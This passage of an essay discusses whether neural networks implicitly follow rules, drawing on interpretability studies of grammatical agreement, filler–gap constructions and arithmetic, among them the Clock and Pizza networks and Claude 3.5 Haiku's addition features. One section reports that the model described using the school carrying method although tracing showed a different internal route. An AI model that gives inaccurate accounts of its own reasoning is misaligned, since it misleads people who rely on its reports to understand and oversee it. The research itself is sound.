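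The values these units stored differed for singular and plural subjects and lasted until the verb, and their outgoing weights favoured verbs of the matching number. This evidence matters because damaging the units would not by itself show that they carry the subject's number, as Davies's grid of memory cells illustrates. A third unit stayed active from the subject to the verb, even across a clause with its own verb. Its unusually strong connections to the two number units kept new nouns from changing their stored values in the meantime. This third unit could be a common cause of agreement with singular and plural subjects, although Lakretz and colleagues removed it only together with other units that tracked sentence structure.

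The nearest-noun rule also operated in this network. Ten other units stored the number (singular or plural) of the latest noun and updated it at each new noun. Removing these ten made the network worse at easy sentences such as "The boy greets", whereas removing either of the two long-range units made little difference. The long-range units nearly always held the right number even when the network chose the wrong verb, so interference from the ten short-range units may have caused the errors.

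### One mechanism or several

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) looked for a similar division in transformers. They tested five sizes of GPT-2 on sentences with six kinds of structure. For each neuron, they replaced its activation with the one it would have had if the subject had been, say, "authors" instead of "author", and measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the other form of the verb.

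When the verb came directly after its subject, the neurons' effects grew steadily towards the last layers. When anything stood between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the upper-middle layers and then fell to zero. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, and they found the same division in Transformer-XL. In a third model, XLNet, the effects followed a similar pattern across the layers for all the sentences. XLNet was trained on words in many different orders, which may have kept it from developing a separate mechanism for neighbouring words. However, its most important neurons overlapped less from one structure to another than the other two models' did, which is hard to reconcile with a single mechanism.

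A profile across layers is indirect evidence, since one mechanism could perhaps produce different profiles in different sentences. GPT-2 also seems to show traces of the nearest-noun rule. Two adverbs between subject and verb hardly weakened its preference for the right verb form. A phrase of the same length that contained a noun weakened it more, especially when the noun differed in number from the subject.

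So whether these networks implicitly follow the agreement rule depends on which pattern one chooses. In the recurrent network, agreement has a common cause when a plural subject is separated from its verb, but apparently not in all cases.

A mechanism for subject–verb agreement may also handle other kinds of agreement, as in "these keys" and "the girls saw themselves". Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of 67 points of grammar, they picked the 1% of units whose activations differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. Two tests of subject–verb agreement had 40% of these units in common on average, compared with 1% expected by chance. Tests of different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23%, while tests of agreement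 shared only 6% to 8% with tests of other grammar.

This suggests that the different kinds of agreement share some machinery, but only a modest amount. Units that reacted when the researchers replaced a noun or verb with another suitable word overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, nearly as much as some kinds of agreement overlapped with each other. Removing the units for one point of grammar lowered accuracy on it by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. But Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their analysis as mainly correlational, and they did not show that the shared units do the same job in each kind of agreement.

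### Phrases away from their usual place

Swapping a state from one kind of sentence into another is a more direct test. Boguraev and colleagues did this with *filler–gap* constructions. In "I know who the man liked", the *filler* is "who", which is the object of "liked" but stands at the front of its clause. This leaves a *gap* after the verb, where an object would normally be. If we replace "who" with "that", the sentence needs an object, such as "him". The rule is roughly that a verb's object position stays empty if an earlier filler belongs there.

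According to many linguistic theories, questions, relative clauses and several other constructions share this rule despite their differences. The table shows the seven constructions in the study and how often each occurred in a collection of 16,622 sentences from the web.

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Occurrences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded question with "know" | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him. | 308, including "wonder" |
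| Embedded question with "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked. | I wonder if the man liked him. | (see above) |
| Direct question | Who did the man like? | Did the man like him? | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was … | The boy and the man liked him. | 504 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy. | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was … | That the man liked it … | 6 |
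| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy. | 6 |

The researchers used distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction along which a swap has the predicted effect. They searched every layer of Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, at each word from the filler to the verb. In one experiment they searched with a single construction and tested the direction on the others. In another they searched with all but one of the constructions and tested the direction on the one left out.

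They scored each swap by how much it changed the odds of the two continuations. Suppose "him" is 20 times as likely as a full stop before the swap, and the full stop is 5 times as likely as "him" afterwards. The odds have changed by a factor of 100, and the score is the natural logarithm of that factor, about 4.6. *Transfer* is the score on a new construction divided by the score on the constructions used in the search, so 100% means the swap works equally well on both.

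The fillers also differed in *animacy*, meaning whether they stood for a living thing ("who") or not ("what"). The grammatical rule is the same for both. The next table gives transfer in the 1.4-billion model, calculated from the regression that Boguraev and colleagues fitted to their scores. In each case, 100% is the score for the constructions used in the search, with fillers of the same animacy.

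| Word at which they made the swap | New construction, same animacy | Same constructions, other animacy | New construction, other animacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The filler ("who") | 49% | 29% | 13% |
| "the" | 62% | 64% | 46% |
| The noun ("man") | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| The verb ("liked") | 94% | 61% | 59% |

The larger models gave similar results. For a new construction with the same animacy, transfer was 88% and 97% at the verb, and 46% and 41% at the filler.

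The high figures at the verb are the easiest to explain away, because the model is about to choose the next word there, and a direction that just favoured a full stop over "him" would work in several constructions. To check this, the researchers included sentences in which the choice between a full stop and "him" depends on whether the verb takes an object, as "liked" does and "ran" doesn't. Transfer to these sentences and to subject–verb agreement was significantly lower, so the direction seems to have something to do with fillers. Swaps at earlier words are even more informative, because the model has to carry the change forward to the verb. About half to two thirds of the effect transfers at those words.

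### What limited the sharing

Changing "who" to "what" within the same constructions reduced the effect at the filler more than moving to a new construction did. A rule stated only in terms of fillers and gaps would not predict this. The model seems to represent the presence of a filler partly together with what kind of thing the filler is.

Directions from one-clause sentences also transferred less well to longer sentences. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", the filler "who" belongs to the second verb, "liked". The directions worked well up to "nurse", where the model can't yet tell that a second clause is coming. They lost much of their effect at "said" and recovered some of it by "liked".

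Frequency seemed to matter too. Directions from common constructions tended to transfer to others, and rare constructions such as pseudo-clefts tended to benefit from this transfer. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that pseudo-clefts are too rare for a model to develop a separate mechanism for them, so it uses the one for similar, more common constructions. But relative clauses were the most common construction and transferred poorly to others, while topicalisation was rare and benefited little. The researchers attribute both exceptions to grammatical differences from the other constructions. This explanation is plausible, but with only seven constructions it is hard to separate the effect of frequency from that of similarity.

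If two constructions have a common cause, one would expect the shared state to work both ways, so it is puzzling when transfer works only one way. This may happen because a search with a rare construction finds a direction specific to that construction, even though a shared direction would also have worked.

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, tested questions and topicalisation in a small model trained on up to 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by the age of twelve. They found signs of a mechanism shared by the two constructions, but it varied with the words used. The model also needed far more text to develop it than children seem to need, since children show some sensitivity to filler–gap sentences at about 18 months.

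### A check without a search

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) raise two objections to the transfer experiments. First, different attention heads could produce similar vectors, so a direction that works in two constructions need not have the same origin in both. Second, when they searched for such a direction themselves, it worked much less well on sentences with new words and a new template, which suggests that it was fitted to the examples used to find it.

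The researchers therefore swapped the whole output of one component at a time, which requires no search. The same three attention heads in the middle layers of Pythia 1B carried information from the filler to the verb in the filler–gap constructions, but sentences about capitals, such as "Paris is the capital of", showed a different pattern. Strengthening the three heads improved or maintained the model's accuracy on a separate test of filler–gap sentences, including some kinds the researchers had not used to find the heads.

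It also improved agreement across intervening phrases, so the heads may handle long-distance grammar in general. If so, they are a common cause for filler–gap sentences but are not specific to those sentences.

These results make it less likely that the sharing is a product of the search, although the exact transfer percentages remain doubtful. A successful swap from a question into a cleft is evidence that the heads carry the same information in both, which we couldn't conclude just from finding the same heads at work in both.

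The same method gave a different result for words like "any", which English allows in "No student has liked any" but not in "The student has liked any". According to an early theory, "any" is allowed wherever a general claim implies more specific ones, as "No student ate fruit" implies "No student ate apples". Kumon and Yanaka tested eight constructions that allow "any" and found that the important components differed between them. The method can therefore give evidence against a shared mechanism, which makes its positive result for filler–gap sentences more convincing.

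### How much transfer a rule needs

A swap that worked equally well in all seven constructions would be evidence that the model follows one implicit rule. If it worked only in the construction used to find it, the model would have something like a list of seven rules. Each rule would still cover an unlimited number of sentences, so the model would be doing far more than memorising sentences one by one.

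Partial transfer needs a graded description, and an average of 50% can arise in different ways. The swap might work fully in half of the new sentences and not at all in the rest, which would mean the model follows the rule in only half the cases. Or the swap might have half its usual effect in every sentence, because a shared state and a state specific to the construction both contribute. The shared state would then be common to all the cases but only part of the cause in each. Researchers need the scores for individual sentences to distinguish these possibilities.

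Transfer also differs from generality, which is the share of outputs that change as they should. At the verb, transfer to a new construction with the other animacy was only 59%, but this still corresponds to changing the odds by a factor of nearly 900, which may be enough to change the most likely continuation in most sentences. At the filler, transfer was 13%, which corresponds to a factor of less than 2 and will rarely change the most likely continuation.

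Boguraev and colleagues ask how causally systematic a model's grammar must be for the model to count as following rules. They point out that people make errors and that nearly all theories of grammar allow exceptions, so the rules may be just as fuzzy in people.

### The dispute among linguists

Kyle Mahowald, who worked on the filler–gap study, and Richard Futrell argued in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that language models can inform linguistics without replacing its theories. Their article drew many commentaries. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) quote the critics and reply to them in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*.

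Bolhuis and colleagues call the models "useless for linguistics" because they calculate probabilities from strings of words, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system trained on strings can learn more than facts about strings, and that some grammars are both probabilistic and hierarchical. The recurrent network supports their answer. It was trained only on text, yet one of its units tracked the stretch between a subject and its verb across quite different structures.

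Murphy and colleagues deny that models infer grammar as people do. In one of their tests, a model has to pretend that "glart" is both a noun for alien creatures and a verb for pleasing someone, and then judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald reply that many people would fail this test too, and that a model may use a different process for such judgements than for writing ordinary text. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, adds that children use language in sophisticated ways before they can make explicit judgements about it. A network can likewise follow an implicit rule without being able to make such judgements.

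Lupyan also objects to judging models by how well they fit one theory of language. An intervention has to start from some proposed rule, but a poor result is evidence only that the model doesn't follow that rule. The model may follow another that no linguist has written down.

Resnik accepts that models and people may behave alike but doubts that they do so by similar processes. Sharks and dolphins, for example, both find prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echolocation. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from studying sharks. Resnik's caution is justified, because three attention heads in Pythia don't show how people understand questions, but it doesn't affect the claim that Pythia follows a rule.

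The disagreement closest to Davies's test is about what makes a grammatical rule real. Futrell and Mahowald borrow Dennett's idea of a *real pattern*, one that helps explain and predict behaviour even if no single mechanism corresponds to it. For instance, people believe the moon isn't made of cheese, though most have never thought about it and there may be nothing in their heads that corresponds to the belief. Rules of grammar could be real in the same way. Raphaël Millière is sympathetic but expects more from experiments on models' internal workings. He thinks these can test which algorithm a model uses. Futrell and Mahowald doubt the answers will be so clear-cut and think linguists may have to accept "shades of gray".

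Davies's test allows for degrees, but it requires a common cause. Suppose a simple generalisation predicted where a model writes "any", while a different mechanism produced the word in each construction. The generalisation would describe a real pattern in the model's sentences, but the model would not be following it as an implicit rule.

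## Applying the test to addition

The rule for adding two numbers is undisputed, unlike the rules of grammar, which linguists still debate. Researchers can also easily check a model's output for every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, since there are only 10,000. They can write down rival procedures and calculate how many answers would change if they altered one of the states a procedure uses. The table shows these counts for three procedures that all give 95 for 36 + 59.

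| Procedure | Altered state | Sums that change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A list of memorised sums | The entry for 36 + 59 | 1 |
| The school method of adding digits and carrying | The entry for 6 + 9 in the table of digits | 396 |
| Rotation, like the hand of a clock | The state that holds the angle of the sum | 10,000 |

There are 200 sums with a 6 and a 9 in the ones column and 200 with a 6 and a 9 in the tens column. Four sums are in both groups, so there are 396 different sums.

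### Adding on a clock

Small networks trained on *modular* addition are the best-understood case. The numbers start again after reaching a limit, as the hours do on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock it is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*.

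The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. With a modulus of 12, each step is 30°, so 10 becomes 300° and 3 becomes 90°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0.5 and −0.87 for 300°, and 0 and 1 for 90°. Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle. If a and b are the two angles, then

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

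sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These values belong to 30°, the position of 1. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score nearly as high, at 0.87 on a circle of 12 numbers and 0.998 on a circle of 113. The network therefore repeats the calculation with other step sizes and adds the scores. The table shows how a second circle, with steps of 150°, helps with 10 + 3.

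| Possible answer | Score with steps of 30° | Score with steps of 150° | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13.

Nanda and colleagues' network used five step sizes. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing the five circles reduced its performance to chance, while removing everything at other step sizes slightly improved it. The researchers also found directions in the feed-forward layer that held the cosine and sine of the combined angle, so they knew both that the answers depended on the circles and what the circles contributed.

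This is about as clear a case of an implicit rule as anyone has found. The network computes every sum using the same five circles, and a number has the same embedding in every sum, which gives the shared input property. The rule is modular addition. Like Evans's axiom for combining names and predicates, it covers every input, so there are no other outputs on which to test specificity.

The training history shows that correct answers are weak evidence that a network is following a rule. The circles developed gradually while the network still had its memorised answers, so for a while it contained both a list and a rule. Accuracy on new sums jumped only when training removed the list. The network got the training sums right before, during and after the period when it had both.

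### The same answers by another procedure

Other networks learn the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock. A version with constant attention, which can't weight the two numbers according to context, also placed them on circles but then took the midpoint between them.

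For 10 + 3 modulo 12, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15°, half the angle of the answer. The midpoint for 11 + 2 also lies at 15°, though further from the centre. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. The points closest to a line form two opposite slices of the circle, which is why Zhong and colleagues named the procedure the Pizza.

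The Pizza algorithm has a weakness that the Clock lacks. If two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is at the centre whatever their sum, so 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint. More generally, the score for the right answer shrinks as the two numbers get closer to opposite positions. On a single circle, the score is 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, whereas the Clock gives 1 for both.

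The researchers used this difference to tell the networks apart. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how independent the correct answer's score was of the distance between the two numbers. The standard network scored 0.85 and the constant-attention network scored 0.17. They also compared the constant-attention network's answer scores with the Pizza and Clock formulas. On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. Someone who tested only the Clock formula might have mistaken the 75% for good evidence that the network used the Clock procedure.

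Quine's question about equivalent grammars has a clear answer for these networks. A user can't tell the two procedures apart from the final answers alone, but researchers can, because the procedures produce different patterns in the scores and removing circles affects them differently. With only its three main circles, the Clock network still got every sum right, while the Pizza network got 91.4% right. With one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8% right.

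Davies's test gives slightly different results for the Clock and Pizza networks. In the Clock network, each circle helps with every sum. In the Pizza network, a circle contributes almost nothing to the sum of two numbers that lie nearly opposite each other on it, so the network depends on its other circles for that sum. The common cause of all the Pizza network's sums is therefore the set of circles rather than any single circle. Both networks still follow the rule of modular addition, because each circle contributes the position of the sum. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that such networks share an abstract algorithm. That would be compatible with Zhong and colleagues' findings, because two systems can follow the same rule in different ways.

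A network's procedure can look more complicated than it is if researchers describe it in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks that learned modular multiplication turn it into addition by treating each number as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, or 1. The networks seemed to need every possible step size until the researchers arranged the numbers by their exponents, which left only a few step sizes.

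### Many partial rules

Language models learn to add from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models treated each number as a single token and gave the answer in one step. The researchers replaced the activations of individual neurons with those from other prompts to find which ones affected the answer. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

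Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to a particular remainder, such as an even first number, or to a pattern of digits. Each neuron raises the right answer's score only slightly. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, a second those from 155 to 165, and a third those that end in 8. Only 158 is raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern.

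They then removed all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Average accuracy fell by 29 percentage points from 95%, and it usually fell more for problems that fitted the pattern than for others. These figures cover addition, subtraction, multiplication and division together. Accuracy did not fall further partly because other heuristics still supported the answer, like the backups that complicate other removal experiments. When the researchers instead removed 25 neurons per layer that matched a given problem, Pythia 6.9B answered almost no problems correctly.

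A memorised list doesn't explain these results well. Llama 3 8B can handle about half a million sums with single-token answers, and the removals affected whole families of problems. Each family has a common cause. For example, a neuron for results from 150 to 180 supports answers in that range, which is exactly what those problems have in common. By Davies's test, the model would therefore follow many narrow, overlapping rules. It follows them imperfectly, because some neurons miss cases that fit their pattern. When the model got a problem wrong, there was no shortage of matching neurons, but they gave the right answer less support.

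### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. Each model's representations of the numbers lay roughly on a *helix*, a shape like a spiral staircase. The helix combines a line, along which the numbers increase, with circles on which positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, 36 and 46 have the same position on the circle that repeats every 10.

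The line needs one value and each of the four circles needs two, so nine values describe a number's position. To test whether GPT-J uses them, the researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and then inserted a state for the right one. Inserting the complete state raised the right answer's score by 8.34. A state rebuilt from the nine values raised it by 7.21, a general-purpose summary of the same size by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the helix's result.

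According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J then adds by a version of the Clock. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. In some layers, nine values for the sum's helix were a better substitute for the state at the last token than a general summary with 27 values.

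The model's errors are also evidence against its using the school method. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% exactly 10 too high. Forgotten carries would produce low answers mostly when the last digits add up to ten or more, but the low answers were no more common in those cases. Errors of 10 make sense if later layers read the circle with period 10 correctly but select the wrong turn of the staircase.

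Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helices for the two numbers and the helix for their sum, but they couldn't isolate the crucial step, the calculation that turns the first two helices into the third. They suspect that it uses the same trigonometric identities as the small networks.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 could take its input from the circle with period 10, and a neuron that favours a range of answers could take its input from the line or from the circle with period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J could solve 80% of the problems with about 1% of its neurons. When they replaced these neurons' inputs with values from a formula based on the helix, the model kept about three quarters of its performance. So the heuristics may largely be ways of reading the helix.

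There is still disagreement about what comes before the heuristics. If a model first forms one state for the sum and all the later neurons take it as input, its answers to all two-digit additions have a common cause, and the implicit rule is addition. If each neuron separately detects its own pattern in the two numbers, the answers share only the step in which the neurons' contributions add up. That step is too general to count as a common cause, because it would also add up contributions from memorised answers.

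The evidence suggests that GPT-J has a state that represents the sum, though the missing step makes this less certain. The case is weaker for Llama, because the sum's helix explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses modified or additional methods. Nikankin and colleagues drew their main examples from the closely related Llama 3 8B, so both teams could be right about the models they studied most closely.

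### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a single sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company had released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, made up of 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then traced which features led to the answer and tested some of these connections by changing activations in the original model.

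"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to complete "36+59=". One path estimates the size of the answer, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit, with a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leading to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

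The feature for 6 and 9 acts like an entry in a table of one-digit sums. It was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a list of astronomical measurements, one period began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45. In an academic reference, the feature helped predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

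This swap is particularly good evidence because it shows that the feature contributes a last digit, not just that the answer depends on the feature. The feature also meets Davies's condition on inputs, since something about each of these very different texts activates it. It embodies a narrow rule: "if one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, the answer ends in 5". This rule covers 200 of the 10,000 two-digit sums. A complete set would have 55 such rules, one for each pair of digits regardless of order.

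So the model uses a table, but each entry is a rule for many sums. Davies's test distinguishes this table of digits from a table of whole sums, although Schröder objected that the test can't tell networks from look-up tables. As with Evans's speaker who uses T2, each answer depends on two states, in this case one for the last digits and another for the approximate size. Nobody has found a single state in this model that holds the exact sum for every pair of numbers, so the evidence supports the view that the model follows a set of narrower rules that together produce addition.

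That conclusion rests on a few examples. Lindsey and colleagues measured the features' activity on all 10,000 sums, but activity alone doesn't show how many answers would change if someone altered a feature. They say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

### The model's account of its method

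Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the sum in one word, then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer "95" in this conversation and found the same features as before, including the estimate of size, which the model's explanation omits. The explanation is right that 6 and 9 determine the last digit, but the model did not need to carry a 1, because the estimate already placed the answer in the nineties.

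Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learns. It learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through adjustments to its weights that no text describes. Unlike the rules GPT-4 stated in the wudsy experiment, Claude's explanation came after the answer, so it can't have helped produce the answer. The model can state the school method as an explicit rule while following other rules implicitly.

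### Other formats and longer sums

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tests whether models use the same neurons when a problem is written in a different format. The researchers gave three Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters the same problems as symbols, as Python code and as short stories. The most important neurons overlapped between the formats, and the overlap was greatest for the top 50 to 100 in each layer. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction.

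Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a mechanism and that failures come from differences in how strongly it is active. But they copied activations from layer 16 onwards, where a probe can already read the answer, so the copied neurons may have carried the finished answer. The result is better evidence that the formats share the final steps before the output than that they share the calculation.

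Longer sums need carrying. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems with three ten-digit numbers each. The model writes the answer from left to right, one digit at a time, so it needs the carry from columns it hasn't written yet. For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11. Together they make 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds, and the whole part, 1, is the carry. Adding it to the 5 from the hundreds column gives 6, the first digit of 651.

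Wen and colleagues found that the model's final-layer states varied smoothly with the exact amount, 1.51 in this case, and not only with the carry. They propose that the model makes a noisy estimate of this amount and rounds it down. If the true amount is 0.98, a small error can push the estimate above 1 and make the digit one too high, which was a common kind of mistake.

If Wen and colleagues are right, the carries have a common cause, which also produces the mistakes. A network can then follow a rule implicitly without conforming to it perfectly, just as a worn coin sorter might occasionally misplace a coin. But the researchers rely mostly on probes and maps of the activations. Although they used probes to detect and correct many wrong digits, that doesn't show that the digit the model itself produces depends on the amount.

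### Sums with written working

In all these experiments, the models answered without writing down any working. If a model first writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", it predicts the rest of the text partly from those words, so the carried 1 can affect the tens digit. The school method might then correctly describe how the model gets from the problem to the answer, although the model would still have to find 6 + 9 in one step. Researchers could test this by changing the written 1 to a 2 and checking whether the tens digit changes.

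When a model uses a calculator, the common cause of its right answers is mostly outside the network. The calculator does the adding, while the model has to recognise that the text calls for a sum, pass on the right numbers and copy the result. A model that gets every long sum right with written working or a calculator may therefore still add two-digit numbers by rotation, by partial rules or from a table when it answers in one step.

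## What an implicit rule explains, and whether it is knowledge

The Clock and Pizza networks follow the same rule of modular addition but calculate their answers differently. So saying that a network follows an implicit rule does not fully explain how it works, even when all the evidence supports the rule.

### Between the function and the algorithm

Davies used an idea from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke to describe what an implicit rule explains. In 1986, Peacocke proposed adding a level to David Marr's scheme, between the levels of function and algorithm. An explanation at this level, which he called *level 1.5*, specifies what information the algorithm draws on. Naming an implicit rule identifies this information but leaves open how the system uses it. The table compares the two networks that add modulo 59 with an imaginary one that has memorised every sum.

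| Level | Clock | Pizza | Memorised list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: the function | Addition modulo 59 | Addition modulo 59 | Addition modulo 59 |
| 1.5: the information | One rule for all pairs of numbers | One rule for all pairs of numbers | 3,481 separate sums |
| 2: the algorithm | Combine two angles | Find the midpoint and the line it lies on | Recall the entry for the pair |

An implicit rule is thus part of a how-explanation, which would describe the whole internal process. The rule excludes the list but doesn't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, and that difference can matter. For example, removing circles harmed the Pizza network more than the Clock network, which the rule of addition gives no reason to expect.

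A rule also leaves less open when it is stated in more detail. "Add the two numbers" leaves open nearly everything about the process, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5 leaves open much less. A complete set of such rules, with an explanation of how the model combines the last digit with its estimate of the sum's size, would come close to an algorithm.

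### What each description predicts

A partial how-explanation can still be more useful than other descriptions of the same network. The next table shows what four descriptions predict for a network that answers questions about the Eiffel Tower.

| Description | New prompts about the tower's location | A change inside the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A summary of behaviour | "Paris", if the pattern continues | No prediction |
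| A list of the parts involved | The same parts will probably be involved | Damage to these parts will disturb some answers |
| All the weights | The exact output, after a separate calculation for each prompt | The exact output, again after separate calculations |
| An implicit rule and its common cause | "Paris" for prompts that have the shared input property, and perhaps a failure for others | The tower answers change together, while most others stay the same |

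Knowing the rule lets us predict that the answers to all 40 tower prompts will change together. The weights allow the most precise predictions, but someone who has only the weights has to run all 40 prompts to discover this.

In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) recommend studying complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by working out what each part does and how the parts work together. Such an explanation could include both an implicit rule and the steps that the rule leaves out.

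### Explanations as claims about rules

People who explain an AI system's decisions often imply a rule. If a bank says that its system rejected an application because the applicant's income was too low, the bank implies a rule that leads from low income to rejection. Lam (2022), in *Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge*, proposes treating every explanation of an AI system as expressing a rule. The explanation then needs support, which researchers can provide by locating the rule inside the system.

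In Lam's view, many popular methods for explaining networks do too little to establish that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule. LIME, for example, makes small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Lam regards this as a merely statistical argument for the explanation. Lam thinks only methods like those of the researcher Chris Olah, who looks for interpretable components inside networks, do enough. Budding remarks that Lam doesn't show that networks can have tacit knowledge.

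An advantage of Lam's proposal is that an explanation can fit all the outputs and still be false. But locating a rule is not enough to establish it, since successfully editing a fact turned out to be little evidence of where a model had stored it. Researchers also have to show what the located component contributes.

A rule that holds only approximately may not explain every decision that fits it. Suppose a bank's system rejects 100 applicants with low incomes. In 97 cases, an internal state that registers low income causes the rejection, while in the other three the applicant's address does. The system contains a rule of rejecting people with low incomes, and all 100 rejections fit it, but if the bank cites that rule to explain them, its explanation is false for three people. Explaining a particular decision therefore requires showing that the common cause, here the state that registers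 low income, produced it.

### Extracting an explanation from a network

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the bolder claim that neural networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, and that researchers can extract them. A network that handles new inputs well has picked up regularities in its training data, and these leave a structure inside it. The ideal explanation would describe the network's computations in terms of that structure. An actual explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that the activations it predicts for each layer, and not only the outputs, closely match the network's own.

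The word "contain" is a little misleading. A network that executes a rule contains what makes the explanation true, but the researcher has to state the explanation, just as a volcano contains the causes of its eruptions and a geologist explains them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi need only this weaker claim, since their main point is that an explanation can be right or wrong about something inside the network.

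Because faithfulness comes in degrees, it suits approximate rules better than a yes-or-no test does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that models may have memorised some answers or rely on faulty heuristics. But the measure doesn't apply directly to a rule at level 1.5. "This network adds modulo 59" doesn't predict the activations in any layer, so someone would first have to add an algorithm, such as the Clock. If the Clock then matched the activations badly, the rule of addition might still be correct.

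Like an average transfer score, a single degree of match can hide whether a network follows the rule with a few exceptions or follows a different rule with similar results. Even a wrong explanation can match fairly well, as the Clock formula did for the Pizza network.

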